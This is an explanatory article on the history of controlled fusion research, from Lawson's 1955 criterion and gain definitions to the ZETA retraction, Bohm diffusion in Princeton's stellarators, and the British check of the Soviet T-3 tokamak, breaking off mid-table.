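# Controlled Fusion Research since the 1950s: Measured Progress, Missed Power-Plant Dates, and the Comparison with AI Alignment

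## What a fusion power plant must achieve and how progress toward it is measured

Controlled fusion is the joining of light atomic nuclei in a machine that can capture the energy they release. Fusion powers stars and hydrogen bombs, but a power plant would have to produce it steadily, or in a long series of small bursts, and send out more electricity than it uses. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had experiments under way by 1957, and governments and private companies have built many more since. None has delivered net electricity, but for almost all that time researchers have been able to measure how far short they were. A 1955 calculation shows how the energy a fusion fuel gives back depends on its temperature, its density and how long it holds its heat, all of which experimenters can measure long before anyone builds a power plant.

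### The reaction and its temperature

The fusion reaction of most interest for generating electricity joins deuterium and tritium (D-T), two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus and a neutron, which share 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of kinetic energy. Because momentum is conserved, the lighter particle gets more of this energy, so the neutron carries 14.1 MeV and the helium nucleus 3.5 MeV.

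Only the helium nucleus's share of the fusion energy, one fifth of the total, is available to keep the fuel hot and the reaction going. The helium nucleus carries an electric charge, so a magnetic field can hold it inside the fuel, where it slows down and transfers its energy to the surrounding particles. The neutron has no charge and leaves the fuel at once. A thick blanket around the machine absorbs it, and the resulting heat can drive a conventional turbine.

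Other fuels exist, but D-T nuclei are about 100 times more likely to fuse than pairs of deuterium nuclei at the temperatures magnetic machines can reach, according to the University of Texas' *Nuclear Fusion Reactions*. The Earth has no natural source of tritium, though, so a plant would have to breed its own by letting the escaping neutrons strike lithium in the blanket.

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide fast enough to come within reach of the short-range nuclear force. The hotter the gas, the faster its nuclei move. Plasma physicists state temperature as an energy in thousands of electronvolts (keV), with 1 keV corresponding to about 11.6 million degrees. Reactivity measures how readily a fuel fuses at a given temperature. It is the chance of fusion in a collision times the speed of the collision, averaged over all the speeds present.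 *Analysis of an Improved Fusion Reaction Rate Model* (Heltemes, Moses and Santarius, 2005) tabulates reactivity for D-T fuel. It rises nearly 17,000-fold between 1 and 10 keV and almost fourfold between 10 and 20 keV, and it stops rising above 50 keV. This is why the usual target is 100 to 200 million degrees. At far lower temperatures, the electrons have already separated from the nuclei and the gas has become a plasma.

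### Two ways of holding the fuel

Contact with a solid wall would cool such a plasma. Magnetic confinement keeps the plasma away from the wall by using a magnetic field, since charged particles spiral around field lines and do not easily cross them. Most of the leading machines bend the field into a ring. In a tokamak, a current through the plasma supplies part of the field, while in a stellarator, external coils supply all of it. The plasma is about a million times less dense than air, according to *Lawson's magic formula* (Dooley, 2013), and it has to keep its heat for about a second.

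Inertial confinement relies only on the fuel's own inertia, rather than a magnetic field, to hold the fuel together. Usually, lasers heat either the outer surface of a small fuel capsule or a metal enclosure that bathes the capsule in X-rays. The surface burns off, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward. A hot spot forms at the centre and starts to fuse, and the burn spreads into the colder, denser fuel around it. All this has to happen before the capsule flies apart.

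Both methods require about the same product of density and confinement time. Fasoli (2025), in *Nuclear Fusion and Plasma Physics*, gives round figures of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre for one second in a magnetic machine, and 10³¹ particles per cubic metre for a hundred-billionth of a second in a capsule. The product is about 10²⁰ in each case. At 15 keV the magnetic plasma has a pressure of about five atmospheres, while the capsule must reach roughly a trillion.

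### Lawson's calculation

That shared number goes back to John Lawson, a young engineer who set out in 1955 to work out how difficult fusion power would be to achieve. Dooley writes that Lawson's colleagues were optimistic and that he wanted to prove to himself that they were right. His report remained secret until 1957. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his work in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

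He began with a plasma that loses heat only by radiation. Electrons emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them (a process called bremsstrahlung), and no magnetic field can keep those X-rays in. Helium heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density, so which is larger depends only on temperature. Below the ideal ignition temperature of 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees, a D-T plasma radiates more energy than its helium nuclei return to it, and no improvement in confinement can make it sustain itself.

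Lawson then considered a pulsed reactor that heats the fuel, keeps it hot for a time and lets all the fusion products escape. He found that the energy gain, fusion energy out divided by heating energy in, depends only on the temperature and on the product of density and pulse length. He also asked what gain would make such a reactor useful, assuming that a plant can turn a third of all the heat that comes out, including the heat it first put in, back into useful energy. For each unit of heating, the output is the gain plus one, and a third of that has to exceed one unit, so the gain has to exceed 2. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, point out that this was the original sense of Lawson's criteria. Most people now use "Lawson criterion" for a harder condition, ignition, in which the plasma heats itself without outside power.

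### Deriving the ignition condition

The modern form of Lawson's criterion includes the heat that leaks from the plasma, which Lawson left out. Ignoring radiation at first makes the criterion simpler.

Take a cubic metre of plasma with n nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, and n electrons. Each deuterium nucleus can meet any of the tritium nuclei, so the number of reactions per second is (n/2) × (n/2) × ⟨σv⟩, where ⟨σv⟩ is the reactivity. Every reaction leaves 3.5 MeV behind in its helium nucleus. The heating is therefore

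n² × ⟨σv⟩ × 3.5 MeV / 4.

At temperature T, in energy units, each particle has an average energy of 3T/2. There are 2n particles, counting the electrons, so the plasma stores 3nT of heat. The energy confinement time, τ, is this stored heat divided by the rate at which heat escapes, so the plasma loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ.

The University of Texas' *Lawson Criterion* treats this last step as a definition that does not specify how the heat escapes. An experimenter can measure τ on an existing machine without a theory of the heat loss. Predicting τ for a machine that nobody has built is much harder.

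At ignition the heating equals the loss. Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling one n from each side gives

nτ = 12T / (⟨σv⟩ × 3.5 MeV).

At 10 keV, the numerator is 120 keV. The denominator is the reactivity, 1.14 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, times 3,500 keV, which equals 3.99 × 10⁻¹⁹. Dividing gives nτ = 3.0 × 10²⁰. Multiplying this by the temperature gives the triple product, nTτ, the figure that fusion researchers quote most often.

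| Temperature | Reactivity (m³/s) | nτ for ignition (s/m³) | Triple product for ignition (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keV | 1.14 × 10⁻²² | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| 15 keV | 2.74 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| 20 keV | 4.33 × 10⁻²² | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²¹ |

The reactivities at 10 and 20 keV come from the table in Heltemes and colleagues, and the one at 15 keV comes from the accompanying formula. From 10 to 20 keV, the required nτ falls by almost half, but the triple product barely changes because reactivity grows roughly as the square of the temperature. A triple product of about 3 × 10²¹ is therefore a fair target across the range. Wurzel and Hsu include radiation losses and find a minimum of 2.9 × 10²¹ at 14 keV, a few per cent above the result without them.

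The triple product also has a practical advantage for magnetic machines. Density times temperature is proportional to pressure, and a magnetic field can hold only so much pressure before the plasma becomes unstable. At that limit, the best operating temperature is the one that requires the smallest triple product, and the remaining quantity to improve is the confinement time.

Real plasmas need somewhat more than the formula suggests. They are hotter and denser in the middle than at the edge, so the central values that experimenters usually report are higher than the average for the whole plasma. Atoms knocked off the walls also radiate strongly and displace fuel.

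### How much of the way is a gain of 1?

A power plant can work without ignition if it keeps some outside heating on. Let the gain, Q, be the fusion power divided by that heating power. Helium carries a fifth of the fusion power, so the outside heating equals 5/Q times the helium heating, and the total is the helium heating times (1 + 5/Q). The rest of the derivation stays the same, so reaching a gain of Q requires the ignition value divided by (1 + 5/Q).

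Breakeven (Q = 1) requires a triple product of about 5 × 10²⁰, one sixth of the ignition value. Q = 5 requires half the ignition value, and at that point helium and outside heating contribute equally. Q = 10 requires two thirds, or about 2 × 10²¹. Going from Q = 1 to Q = 10 takes a fourfold increase in the triple product, but a further increase of only 50% leads to ignition. At the bottom of the scale, a machine can improve its triple product a hundredfold and still produce a negligible amount of fusion energy, so its progress is visible in the triple product but not in the energy output.

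Tokamak Energy's compact tokamak, ST40, shows how researchers calculate the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu used published data from a steady moment 56 milliseconds into a pulse, when the plasma held about 24.5 kilojoules of heat and absorbed about 2 megawatts. Dividing the heat by the power gives an energy confinement time of 12 milliseconds. Multiplying that time by the density of 5.5 × 10¹⁹ ions per cubic metre and the temperature of 9.6 keV at the centre gives a triple product of 6.3 × 10¹⁸. Ignition would require a value 450 to 500 times as large.

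The same formula applies to a laser capsule but is derived from a different balance. During a burn lasting τ, the time before the fuel flies apart, the helium nuclei must deposit as much heat as the hot spot already contains, 3nT. Solving for nτ again gives 12T divided by the product of the reactivity and 3.5 MeV, but heat leakage does not enter the calculation. This idealised threshold is too low for the burn times that experimenters measure, so Wurzel and Hsu set it three times higher when they use those times.

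### Four kinds of gain, and three meanings of ignition

"Gain" always means energy out divided by energy in, and much confusion about fusion results comes from not stating where the input is measured. In a hypothetical magnetic plant, 50 megawatts of heating enter the vessel and the plasma produces 500 megawatts of fusion power. For magnetic machines, Wurzel and Hsu give typical efficiencies of 90 per cent for the fuel's absorption of the heating, 70 per cent for turning electricity into heating, and 40 per cent for turning heat into electricity.

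| Kind of gain | Definition | In this plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Fusion power / heating the fuel absorbs | 500/45 = 11 |
| Scientific gain | Fusion power / heating delivered to the plasma or target | 500/50 = 10 |
| Wall-plug gain | Fusion power / electricity that supplies the heating and control | 500/71 = 7 |
| Engineering gain | Electricity to the grid / electricity the plant uses to run itself | 149/71 = 2.1 |

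Q on its own normally means scientific gain, and "scientific breakeven" means a scientific gain of 1. Fuel gain and scientific gain are so close in magnetic machines that people often use the terms interchangeably, but they differ greatly in laser fusion. When the lasers heat a metal enclosure around the capsule, less than 1 per cent of their energy reaches the fuel, so a scientific gain of 1 implies a fuel gain above 100.

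Lasers also draw far more electricity than they emit as light. Wurzel and Hsu expect them to be 10 per cent efficient, so 50 megawatts of laser light would take 500 megawatts of electricity. The imaginary plant generates only 220 megawatts, so it would run at a heavy loss even though its scientific gain would still be 10. They estimate that practical power needs a scientific gain of at least about 20 from magnetic machines and 100 from lasers. They propose a wall-plug gain of 1, a stricter test than scientific breakeven, as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", named after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

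Ignition has more than one meaning too. In magnetic fusion, it is the state in which the plasma's own heating covers all its losses, so outside heating can fall to zero and Q becomes infinite. For laser fusion, a 1997 review by the US National Academies defined it as getting more fusion energy out than laser energy in, a scientific gain above 1. Laser physicists also use the word for when the hot spot starts fusion burning in the surrounding fuel. The National Ignition Facility, a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, achieved ignition in this last sense in August 2021 but did not meet the Academies' definition until December 2022.

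For laser fusion, these definitions are closer than they sound. So little of the laser energy reaches the fuel that outside heating hardly helps, and the gain has to come from self-heating. With Wurzel and Hsu's efficiencies, their formula gives the nτ needed for a scientific gain of 1 as about 97 per cent of the ignition value for a laser capsule and about 17 per cent for a magnetic plasma. A tokamak can therefore approach breakeven gradually, whereas a laser capsule's gain stays very low until it is almost at ignition and then rises steeply.

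### Where the triple product misleads

Wurzel and Hsu, who helped popularise charts of the triple product, also describe its limits. The main one is that the same triple product can correspond to different values of gain. Temperature and nτ together determine the gain of a magnetic plasma, but their product does not show the value of each.

Density and confinement time trade off freely, so doubling the density and halving the time gives the same gain. Temperature does not trade off in this way because reactivity depends on it steeply and unevenly. By the simple formula, ignition takes a triple product of 6.3 × 10²¹ at 5 keV, twice the figure for the 10 to 20 keV band, and 9.9 × 10²¹ at 50 keV. Below 4.3 keV, no triple product is high enough for ignition.

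Both kinds of error occur in the record. MagLIF, a Sandia National Laboratories experiment that crushes magnetised fuel inside a metal cylinder, has exceeded a triple product of 10²¹. This is level with the line for a gain of 1 on a chart of triple products, but its fuel was at 2.6 keV, far too cold for that line to apply. Among tokamaks, the American TFTR holds the triple-product record because its ion temperatures exceeded 40 keV, but the European JET reached a higher gain.

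In laser fusion, the triple product stops being a useful measure of progress once the capsule ignites. Further gain depends on how far the burn spreads and how much of the surrounding fuel it consumes, which the triple product doesn't measure. The triple product can even fall as gain rises, because a vigorous burn blows the capsule apart sooner and shortens τ. The National Ignition Facility's best shots have lower triple products than some weaker ones. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end the facility's line on their triple-product charts at the shot of August 2021 and plot later results by scientific gain alone.

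Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a particular design sometimes overstate their triple product, especially in unpublished material, by using the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time. If a plasma lasts one second but has an energy confinement time of a hundredth of a second, this inflates the triple product a hundredfold. In their own compilation, Wurzel and Hsu do not combine the best temperature from one shot with the best density and confinement time from a qualitatively different one, and with few exceptions they use only values from peer-reviewed papers.

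Even an accurately reported triple product covers only the physics of energy gain. Wurzel and Hsu give as much weight to a plant's economics and social acceptance as to energy gain. They observe that, as of 2021, most private fusion companies had chosen designs with lower measured temperatures and nτ than the leading tokamaks and lasers, because they expected such plants to be easier to make affordable and socially acceptable.

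## ZETA in 1958: neutrons mistaken for thermonuclear fusion

ZETA, the Zero Energy Thermonuclear Assembly, was the world's largest fusion machine when it started up in August 1957 at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory. Five months later the laboratory's director said he was 90 per cent certain that ZETA had produced thermonuclear fusion, meaning fusion caused by the random motion of nuclei in a hot gas. Harwell withdrew the claim in May 1958. The claim had rested on a neutron count and a temperature estimate, and the researchers had misread both.

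### The pinch and why it breaks up

ZETA was a pinch, a device in which an electric current both confines and heats a plasma. The current creates a magnetic field around itself, and this field pushes the plasma inward, much as two parallel wires attract when their currents flow the same way. A strong enough current pulls the plasma off the walls and squeezes it into a thin, hot column.

A simple calculation made the idea attractive. McClements's *Plasma Instabilities* gives the magnetic field outside a column of radius r carrying a current I as proportional to I/r. Magnetic pressure is proportional to the square of the field, so the pressure squeezing the column is proportional to I²/r². The plasma's outward pressure is proportional to NT/r², where N is the number of nuclei per metre of column and T is the temperature. When the two pressures balance, the radius cancels and T is proportional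 to I²/N, so doubling the current quadruples the temperature. With 10¹⁹ nuclei per metre, about 800,000 amperes should be enough to reach 10 keV, which is hot enough for a reactor.

The balance is unstable. If the column narrows slightly at one point, the whole current still has to pass through the neck, so the squeeze there increases, by 23 per cent if the neck is 10 per cent narrower. The plasma inside can't build up enough pressure to resist because it can escape along the column on either side. The neck keeps shrinking until it cuts the column. Physicists call this the sausage instability because the column by then looks like a string of sausages.

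The kink instability starts with a slight bend in the plasma column. The circular field lines crowd together on the inside of the bend and spread apart on the outside, so the field is stronger on the inside and pushes the bend further out until the column hits the wall.

In both cases the force grows with the distortion, so the distortion grows exponentially. McClements compares this to a ball at the top of a hill, which could stay there in theory but never does in practice. In a column a few centimetres thick, a distortion nearly triples in roughly a microsecond, about the time the nuclei take to cross the column. A distortion that starts at a thousandth of the column's radius grows as large as the radius in roughly seven microseconds.

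Martin Kruskal and Martin Schwarzschild at Princeton predicted in 1954 that a pinch would be unstable to sideways bending. They analysed an idealised column with all the current on its surface, in which the shortest ripples grow infinitely fast. Later calculations with the current spread through the column gave finite growth rates but did not remove the instability.

Experimenters had already run into the problem. Britain and the United States both had working pinches by early 1952, including James Tuck's Perhapsatron at Los Alamos, but the plasma column broke up in all of them. Some American groups then tried to compress the plasma so quickly that it would fuse before the column broke up. Their machines produced neutrons, which at first looked like success.

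The American physicist Stirling Colgate doubted that ZETA's neutrons came from thermonuclear fusion. A plasma conducts electricity better as it gets hotter, so he calculated the temperature from the current and found it far too low for that. The neutrons came from instabilities in the plasma. As a plasma column breaks up, strong electric fields accelerate a few deuterium nuclei to high speed, and some of these fuse with slower nuclei that they hit.

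The Harwell team knew that neutrons could be mistaken for evidence of thermonuclear fusion. In April 1956, sixteen months before ZETA produced its first neutrons, Igor Kurchatov, who led Soviet nuclear research, lectured at Harwell on pinch experiments. His lecture, published as Kurchatov (1956), *The possibility of producing thermonuclear reactions in a gaseous discharge*, described how Soviet researchers had seen neutrons, taken them for a sign of fusion in a hot plasma, and then realised that the plasma was too cold.

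### ZETA's design and its first results

ZETA was designed to suppress the instabilities in two ways. When the plasma column moved towards the thick aluminium wall, it induced currents in the wall that pushed the column back. Coils around the ring also produced a second magnetic field, running lengthwise through the plasma, before the pinch began. The pinch trapped this field and compressed it, raising its strength from about 0.04 to 0.4 tesla. Forming a neck would then require energy to compress the trapped field further, and forming a kink would require energy to stretch it.

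Nobody knew how long this protection would last. In *Stability of a Linear Pinch*, a paper for the 1958 Geneva conference on atomic energy, Bergen Suydam accepted that a trapped lengthwise field stabilises a pinch. But he warned that the two fields gradually mix, and that the plasma might ultimately become unstable again.

ZETA's ring was about three metres across, and its tube was one metre wide, compared with about five centimetres for the newest Perhapsatron. A 150-tonne transformer drove up to 200,000 amperes through the gas. Peter Thonemann, who led the work, thought size was essential for raising both temperature and containment time. Time's *Toward H Power* (February 1958) correctly reported that ZETA kept its pinch off the walls for up to five thousandths of a second, about a thousand times longer than the Perhapsatron did.

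On 30 August 1957, with deuterium in the machine, the team detected about a million neutrons per pulse. They estimated the plasma's temperature from the light emitted by impurity atoms. Each kind of atom emits light at particular wavelengths, and its motion shifts them slightly, so fast random motion broadens the spectral lines. The estimates ranged from 1 to 5 million degrees, and the team calculated that fusion in such a plasma would produce neutrons at a rate within a factor of two of the one they observed.

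This agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. By the standard approximation, deuterium's fusion rate is about ten million times higher at 5 million degrees than at 1 million. Almost any neutron count would therefore have matched some temperature in the range, and a match to within a factor of two was possible only near the top. The broadening was also an unreliable measure of temperature, because turbulent motion of the plasma as a whole widens the lines as heat does.

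### The announcement

Rumours reached the newspapers that autumn, while Britain and the United States were still arranging to publish together. Some British papers accused the Americans of holding back the news so that they could catch up. *Nature* published the results of both countries on 25 January 1958. Despite its title, the Harwell paper, *Controlled Release of Thermonuclear Energy* (Thonemann, Butt and colleagues, 1958), made no strong claim about where the neutrons came from. The journal's editorial was less careful and hailed "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction", as the biographer Austin notes.

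John Cockcroft, Harwell's director and a Nobel laureate, presented the results to about 400 journalists. *Sixty years ago* (2018), a history by the organisation building the ITER tokamak in France, reports that he first said nobody had definitely proved the neutrons to be thermonuclear, and mentioned that earlier machines had produced neutrons that turned out not to be. When reporters kept asking, he said he was "90 percent certain". According to *Time*, he was that certain only that at least some of the neutrons were thermonuclear. Thonemann would not commit himself, and Tuck wanted to know more first.

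These qualifications had little effect. The *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!", and by 28 January a member of Parliament was asking about the "successful experiment at Harwell in fusing hydrogen atoms" (Hansard, 1958).

Cockcroft also told reporters that a power plant would take at least ten years and might take as long as 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. According to the press report *Harnessing H-Power*, he had thought in August 1955 that nobody could make such a forecast. He still had little basis for one in 1958. *Time* noted that fusion would need more than 100 million degrees just to return the energy it consumed, at least twenty times the temperature claimed for ZETA.

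### The test that overturned the claim

Lyman Spitzer, who founded the American fusion programme at Princeton, visited ZETA before the announcement and at first thought the neutrons were probably thermonuclear. After returning home, he calculated that the machine could not have put enough energy into the plasma to heat it to 5 million degrees in the time available. In a note in the same issue of *Nature*, he suggested that "some unknown mechanism" was at work. Colgate, Harold Furth and John Ferguson then calculated the temperatures of all the known pinches from their conductivity and found them about a tenth of those inferred from the neutrons.

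Basil Rose, who worked on a particle accelerator in the same hangar as ZETA, saw how to test more directly whether the neutrons came from thermonuclear fusion. When two slow deuterium nuclei fuse and release a neutron, the neutron carries 2.45 MeV. If one nucleus is moving fast when it hits the other, a neutron emitted in the direction of motion has more energy and one emitted backward has less. For a nucleus accelerated to only 20 keV, the neutron energies are about 2.6 MeV forward and 2.3 MeV backward. In a hot plasma, nuclei move equally in all directions, so the neutron energies spread out around an average that is the same in every direction.

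Cockcroft had said that ZETA produced too few neutrons for their energies to be measured. Rose, Taylor and Wood measured them in February and March 1958 using a high-pressure cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible tracks. Neutrons leave no tracks, but they knock hydrogen nuclei forward, and the tracks of those nuclei show how much energy the neutrons had. The neutrons had a clear directional bias along the current, and the bias reversed when the experimenters reversed the current. Nuclei accelerated along the current would produce such a bias, but a hot plasma could not.

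Time reported that Basil Schonland had announced the retraction for Harwell and had attributed the neutrons to fast atoms hitting slow ones. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said at least 95 per cent of the neutrons were not thermonuclear. Cockcroft maintained that ZETA was "doing exactly the job we expected it would do".

Deuterium nuclei were probably fusing in ZETA, although ITER's history claims that the neutrons had nothing to do with deuterium fusion. Particle accelerators had fused deuterium since 1934, but this kind of fusion cannot lead to a power plant in the way that the claim of thermonuclear fusion implied. Most accelerated nuclei lose their energy in collisions without fusing, so accelerating them takes far more energy than the few reactions release. In a hot plasma, collisions redistribute energy among the nuclei, which can keep colliding until they fuse if the plasma holds its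 heat for long enough.

### How far ZETA was from a reactor

Wurzel and Hsu report that the nuclei in ZETA's 1957 discharges had a temperature of 0.09 keV (about 1 million degrees) and a density of 10²⁰ per cubic metre, with an energy confinement time of a ten-thousandth of a second. The triple product is therefore 9 × 10¹⁴ keV·s/m³, and ignition needs over three million times as much. At 0.09 keV, fusion is so slow that ZETA would have produced less than one thermonuclear neutron per pulse on average.

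If the claimed temperature of 5 million degrees had been right, using the full five-millisecond pulse as the confinement time would have given a triple product of about 2 × 10¹⁷. That is some 240 times the real value but still about 14,000 times too small for ignition. The laboratory could have worked this out from Lawson's report, which was written at Harwell. A correct claim would have been a scientific milestone, but it would have been little help in predicting when a power plant might arrive.

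### What changed afterwards

After ZETA, researchers no longer accepted neutron counts alone as evidence of thermonuclear fusion. They also had to show that the neutrons had no directional bias and that the plasma's temperature, measured independently, was high enough to explain their number.

ZETA's own team helped develop a better way to measure plasma temperature. They shone a laser into the plasma and measured how far the electrons' motion spread the wavelengths of the scattered light. This method, called Thomson scattering, measures electron temperature without relying on impurity atoms or neutrons. After Soviet scientists reported remarkably high temperatures from their T-3 tokamak in 1968, a British team took the method to Moscow to check them.

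ITER's history also credits the fiasco with showing that fusion research could not succeed in secret. The fiasco probably strengthened the case for openness, but Britain and the United States had already agreed in 1957 to release their data and were preparing to do so at the Geneva conference of September 1958.

Harwell had proposed a larger pinch machine, ZETA II, to reach 100 million degrees and produce net power, but dropped it in February 1959. Its replacement was designed on the assumption that plasma has no electrical resistance. Measurements on ZETA suggested that turbulence was carrying heat quickly to the walls, and the team suspected instabilities that occur only in plasma with resistance. William Penney, the new head of the Atomic Energy Authority, cancelled the replacement in August 1960. ZETA ran until 1968 and carried up to 900,000 amperes, but its plasma temperature stayed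 below 0.2 keV.

Those extra years did yield some important physics. Researchers found that, after its turbulent start, the plasma could settle into a quiet period with weaker fluctuations and better confinement. This finding led to the reversed-field pinch, in which the lengthwise field near the wall points opposite to the field in the middle. The best such machine in Wurzel and Hsu's tables, the American MST, reached a triple product of 1.9 × 10¹⁷ in 2009. That is about 200 times ZETA's value, but leading tokamaks had passed 10²⁰ decades earlier.

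Straight pinches have also returned. The American company Zap Energy stabilises them by making the plasma flow along the column at different speeds. Wurzel and Hsu credit its FuZE machine with 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2022. But they had to assume a confinement time based on how long the plasma takes to flow through the pinch, and they call for further study of that assumption.

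## The Model C stellarator and the T-3 tokamak: heat loss that theory had not predicted

Princeton's stellarators, like ZETA, lost heat much faster than their designers had expected. By the mid-1960s, many physicists suspected that every ring-shaped plasma would do the same, in which case a magnetic fusion reactor would have to be impractically large. The Soviet T-3 tokamak gave the first strong evidence against this suspicion in 1968, and a British team confirmed its plasma temperature the following year.

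### Two estimates of how fast a plasma leaks

A charged particle in a magnetic field circles around a field line. In a perfectly calm plasma, it moves to another line only when it collides with another particle, and each collision shifts it by about the radius of its circle. The plasma therefore leaks by a random walk. The diffusion coefficient, D, measures how fast it spreads and is roughly the number of collisions per second times the square of the step. The radius of the circle is proportional to 1/B, where B is the field strength, so D is proportional to 1/B² and doubling the field cuts the leak to a quarter. Heating the plasma also slows the leak, because faster particles collide less often.

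Lyman Spitzer used this classical diffusion in July 1951, in the paper that proposed the stellarator. *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* (Stix, 1998) gives his figures for a D-T plasma one metre across, at 100 million degrees in a field of 2 tesla. Each centimetre of its length would produce 37,000 watts of fusion power. Collisions would carry away 530 watts and radiation another 510, together less than 3 per cent of the output. Spitzer thought the 530 watts was probably about ten times too high.

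The physicist David Bohm had reached a much gloomier estimate from experiments on plasma arcs. His formula is

D = T/(16B),

with T in electronvolts, B in tesla and D in square metres per second. Bohm diffusion falls only as 1/B, and it gets faster as the plasma gets hotter.

Plasma diffusing out of a long cylinder of radius a has a confinement time of about a²/(5.8D), where D is the diffusion coefficient. For a reactor plasma at 15 keV and 5 tesla, with a radius of 2 metres, Bohm's formula gives D = 15,000/80, or 188 square metres per second, so the confinement time is 4/(5.8 × 188), or 3.7 milliseconds. At a typical density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, ignition needs 1.9 seconds, about 500 times as long. Because confinement time grows with the square of the radius, a plasma that leaked at Bohm's rate would need a radius of about 45 metres to ignite.

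Spitzer knew about Bohm's result. Eight days after his first paper, he finished a second one on oscillations that might make a stellarator leak faster than collisions alone would. He wrote that with so many particles and so few collisions, "almost any type of behavior would not be too surprising". He had no way to calculate how large the extra loss would be.

### What Princeton's stellarators measured

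In 1954, when Princeton's only working stellarator was a table-top device with a glass tube, Spitzer and engineers from General Electric and Westinghouse completed a 281-page study of a power plant called Model D. It would have been 165 metres long, with 20,000 tons of magnet coils and a net output of between 0.6 and 17 gigawatts, depending on the magnetic field. The study assumed that confinement would be adequate. According to a project statement from the late 1950s, reproduced in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyman Spitzer Jr.’s Stellarator*, theorists had analysed the stellarator's fundamental concepts and "pronounced them sound".

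The B-3 stellarator, which started up in 1958, lost plasma at about three times Bohm's rate under a wide range of conditions and never held it for more than a few tens of microseconds. Its builders had added helical windings to suppress large-scale instabilities, but the windings made no difference to confinement.

Model C, which began operating in 1961, was much larger. It had a racetrack-shaped tube 12 metres long, a plasma 5 to 7.5 centimetres in radius and a field of about 3.5 tesla. Over a broad range of experiments, its confinement time was proportional to the field and inversely proportional to the electron temperature, as Bohm's formula predicts. The absolute values also fit the formula, which gives between 0.1 and 0.3 milliseconds for a plasma of Model C's size at 0.2 keV. Wurzel and Hsu list a confinement time of 0.1 milliseconds at that temperature.

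The team looked for a fault in the machine. Small errors in a magnetic field can break it up into "islands", closed loops of field that let heat escape faster. According to Stix, the researchers traced the field lines with an electron beam and found large islands only when they deliberately distorted the field, so islands could not account for the losses.

These results were discouraging because fusion requires a hot plasma, and Princeton's plasma leaked faster the more it was heated. Many physicists came to treat Bohm's formula as a general rule for ring-shaped machines, although most of the evidence for it came from a few rather similar stellarators.

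### The claim from Novosibirsk

Spitzer had considered something very like a tokamak in January 1952. He rejected it because a large current in the plasma could not be sustained indefinitely and starting it quickly would probably cause oscillations. Soviet researchers accepted both drawbacks. Their first tokamak, T-1, began operating in 1958 and lost most of its heat as ultraviolet light from impurities, according to Smirnov's *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* (2009). The next machine, T-2, had a metal liner that could be baked at 550 °C to drive out trapped gas, and in stable conditions radiation fell to 30 per cent or less of the heating power. With that loss reduced, the researchers could study how heat leaked through the plasma itself.

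In August 1968, Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, presented results from T-3 and the smaller TM-3 at a conference in Novosibirsk. ITER's *August 1968* reports that he claimed electron temperatures above 10 million degrees, held for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Valery Chuyanov, who then worked at Artsimovich's institute, recalls that the team deliberately announced lower figures than its instruments showed. Many in the audience still did not believe the announced figures.

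Their doubts were mainly about how the Soviet team had measured temperature. The team had inferred the electron temperature from the plasma's total pressure, which slightly weakens the magnetic field inside the plasma. But the electric field that drives a tokamak's current can accelerate a few electrons to very high energies, because fast electrons collide less often than slow ones. If these "runaway" electrons supplied much of the pressure, the bulk of the plasma could be far colder than the team believed. Mel Gottlieb, who directed the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich to put a wire in the plasma to stop the runaways and watch the temperature drop.

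Some physicists also thought the reported temperature of the nuclei was too high. The team had measured it at about 4.5 million degrees from the energies of atoms escaping the plasma. They then calculated it from the number of fusion neutrons and got 5 million, as Tuck and Lubkin (1969) report in *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*. Unlike ZETA's neutron count, this neutron count agreed with a separate measurement of temperature.

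### The Culham measurement

Artsimovich invited Sebastian Pease, the director of Britain's Culham laboratory, to send a team to check T-3's electron temperature. Nicol Peacock, Derek Robinson, Mike Forrest, Peter Wilcock and the technician Harry Jones set up at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute in spring 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how they had to open up the tokamak to fit windows for the laser, and how they had to protect the laser's optics from vibration.

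The technique was Thomson scattering, which ZETA's team had helped develop and Culham had been applying to fusion plasmas for about five years. The laser beam makes electrons in its path oscillate and re-emit some of its light. The faster the electrons are moving, the wider the range of wavelengths in the re-emitted light. At 1 keV, a typical electron moves at about 6 per cent of the speed of light, and the wavelengths of 694-nanometre red light from a ruby laser spread by about 60 nanometres on either side when viewed at right angles to the beam. At 0.1 keV, they spread by only about 20 nanometres.

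The shape of the band shows whether the motion is thermal. Lazarus (1983), in *A comment on the calculation of Te from Thomson scattering data*, describes the usual analysis, which plots the logarithm of the light's intensity against the square of the wavelength shift. Electrons in thermal motion give a straight line, and the hotter they are, the gentler its slope. A few runaways would add faint light at very large shifts but hardly change the slope near the centre, so the method could test Gottlieb's objection directly.

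The main difficulty was the faint signal. In a centimetre of plasma as sparse as T-3's, electrons scatter only about one photon in 70 billion. The team had to distinguish the scattered light from the plasma's own glow and from laser light reflected off the walls.

By early August they had fired the laser into 88 plasma shots, and most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (Peacock et al., 1969) reported values from 0.1 to 1 keV under different conditions. These agreed with the Soviet results wherever the two could be compared directly.

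### How much better T-3 was

Wurzel and Hsu's figures allow a direct comparison with Model C. The Bohm estimates use the formula above and, for T-3, a plasma radius of 15 centimetres, a field of 2.5 tesla and an electron temperature of 1.05 keV.

| | Model C | T-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the nuclei | 0.2 keV | 0.3 keV |
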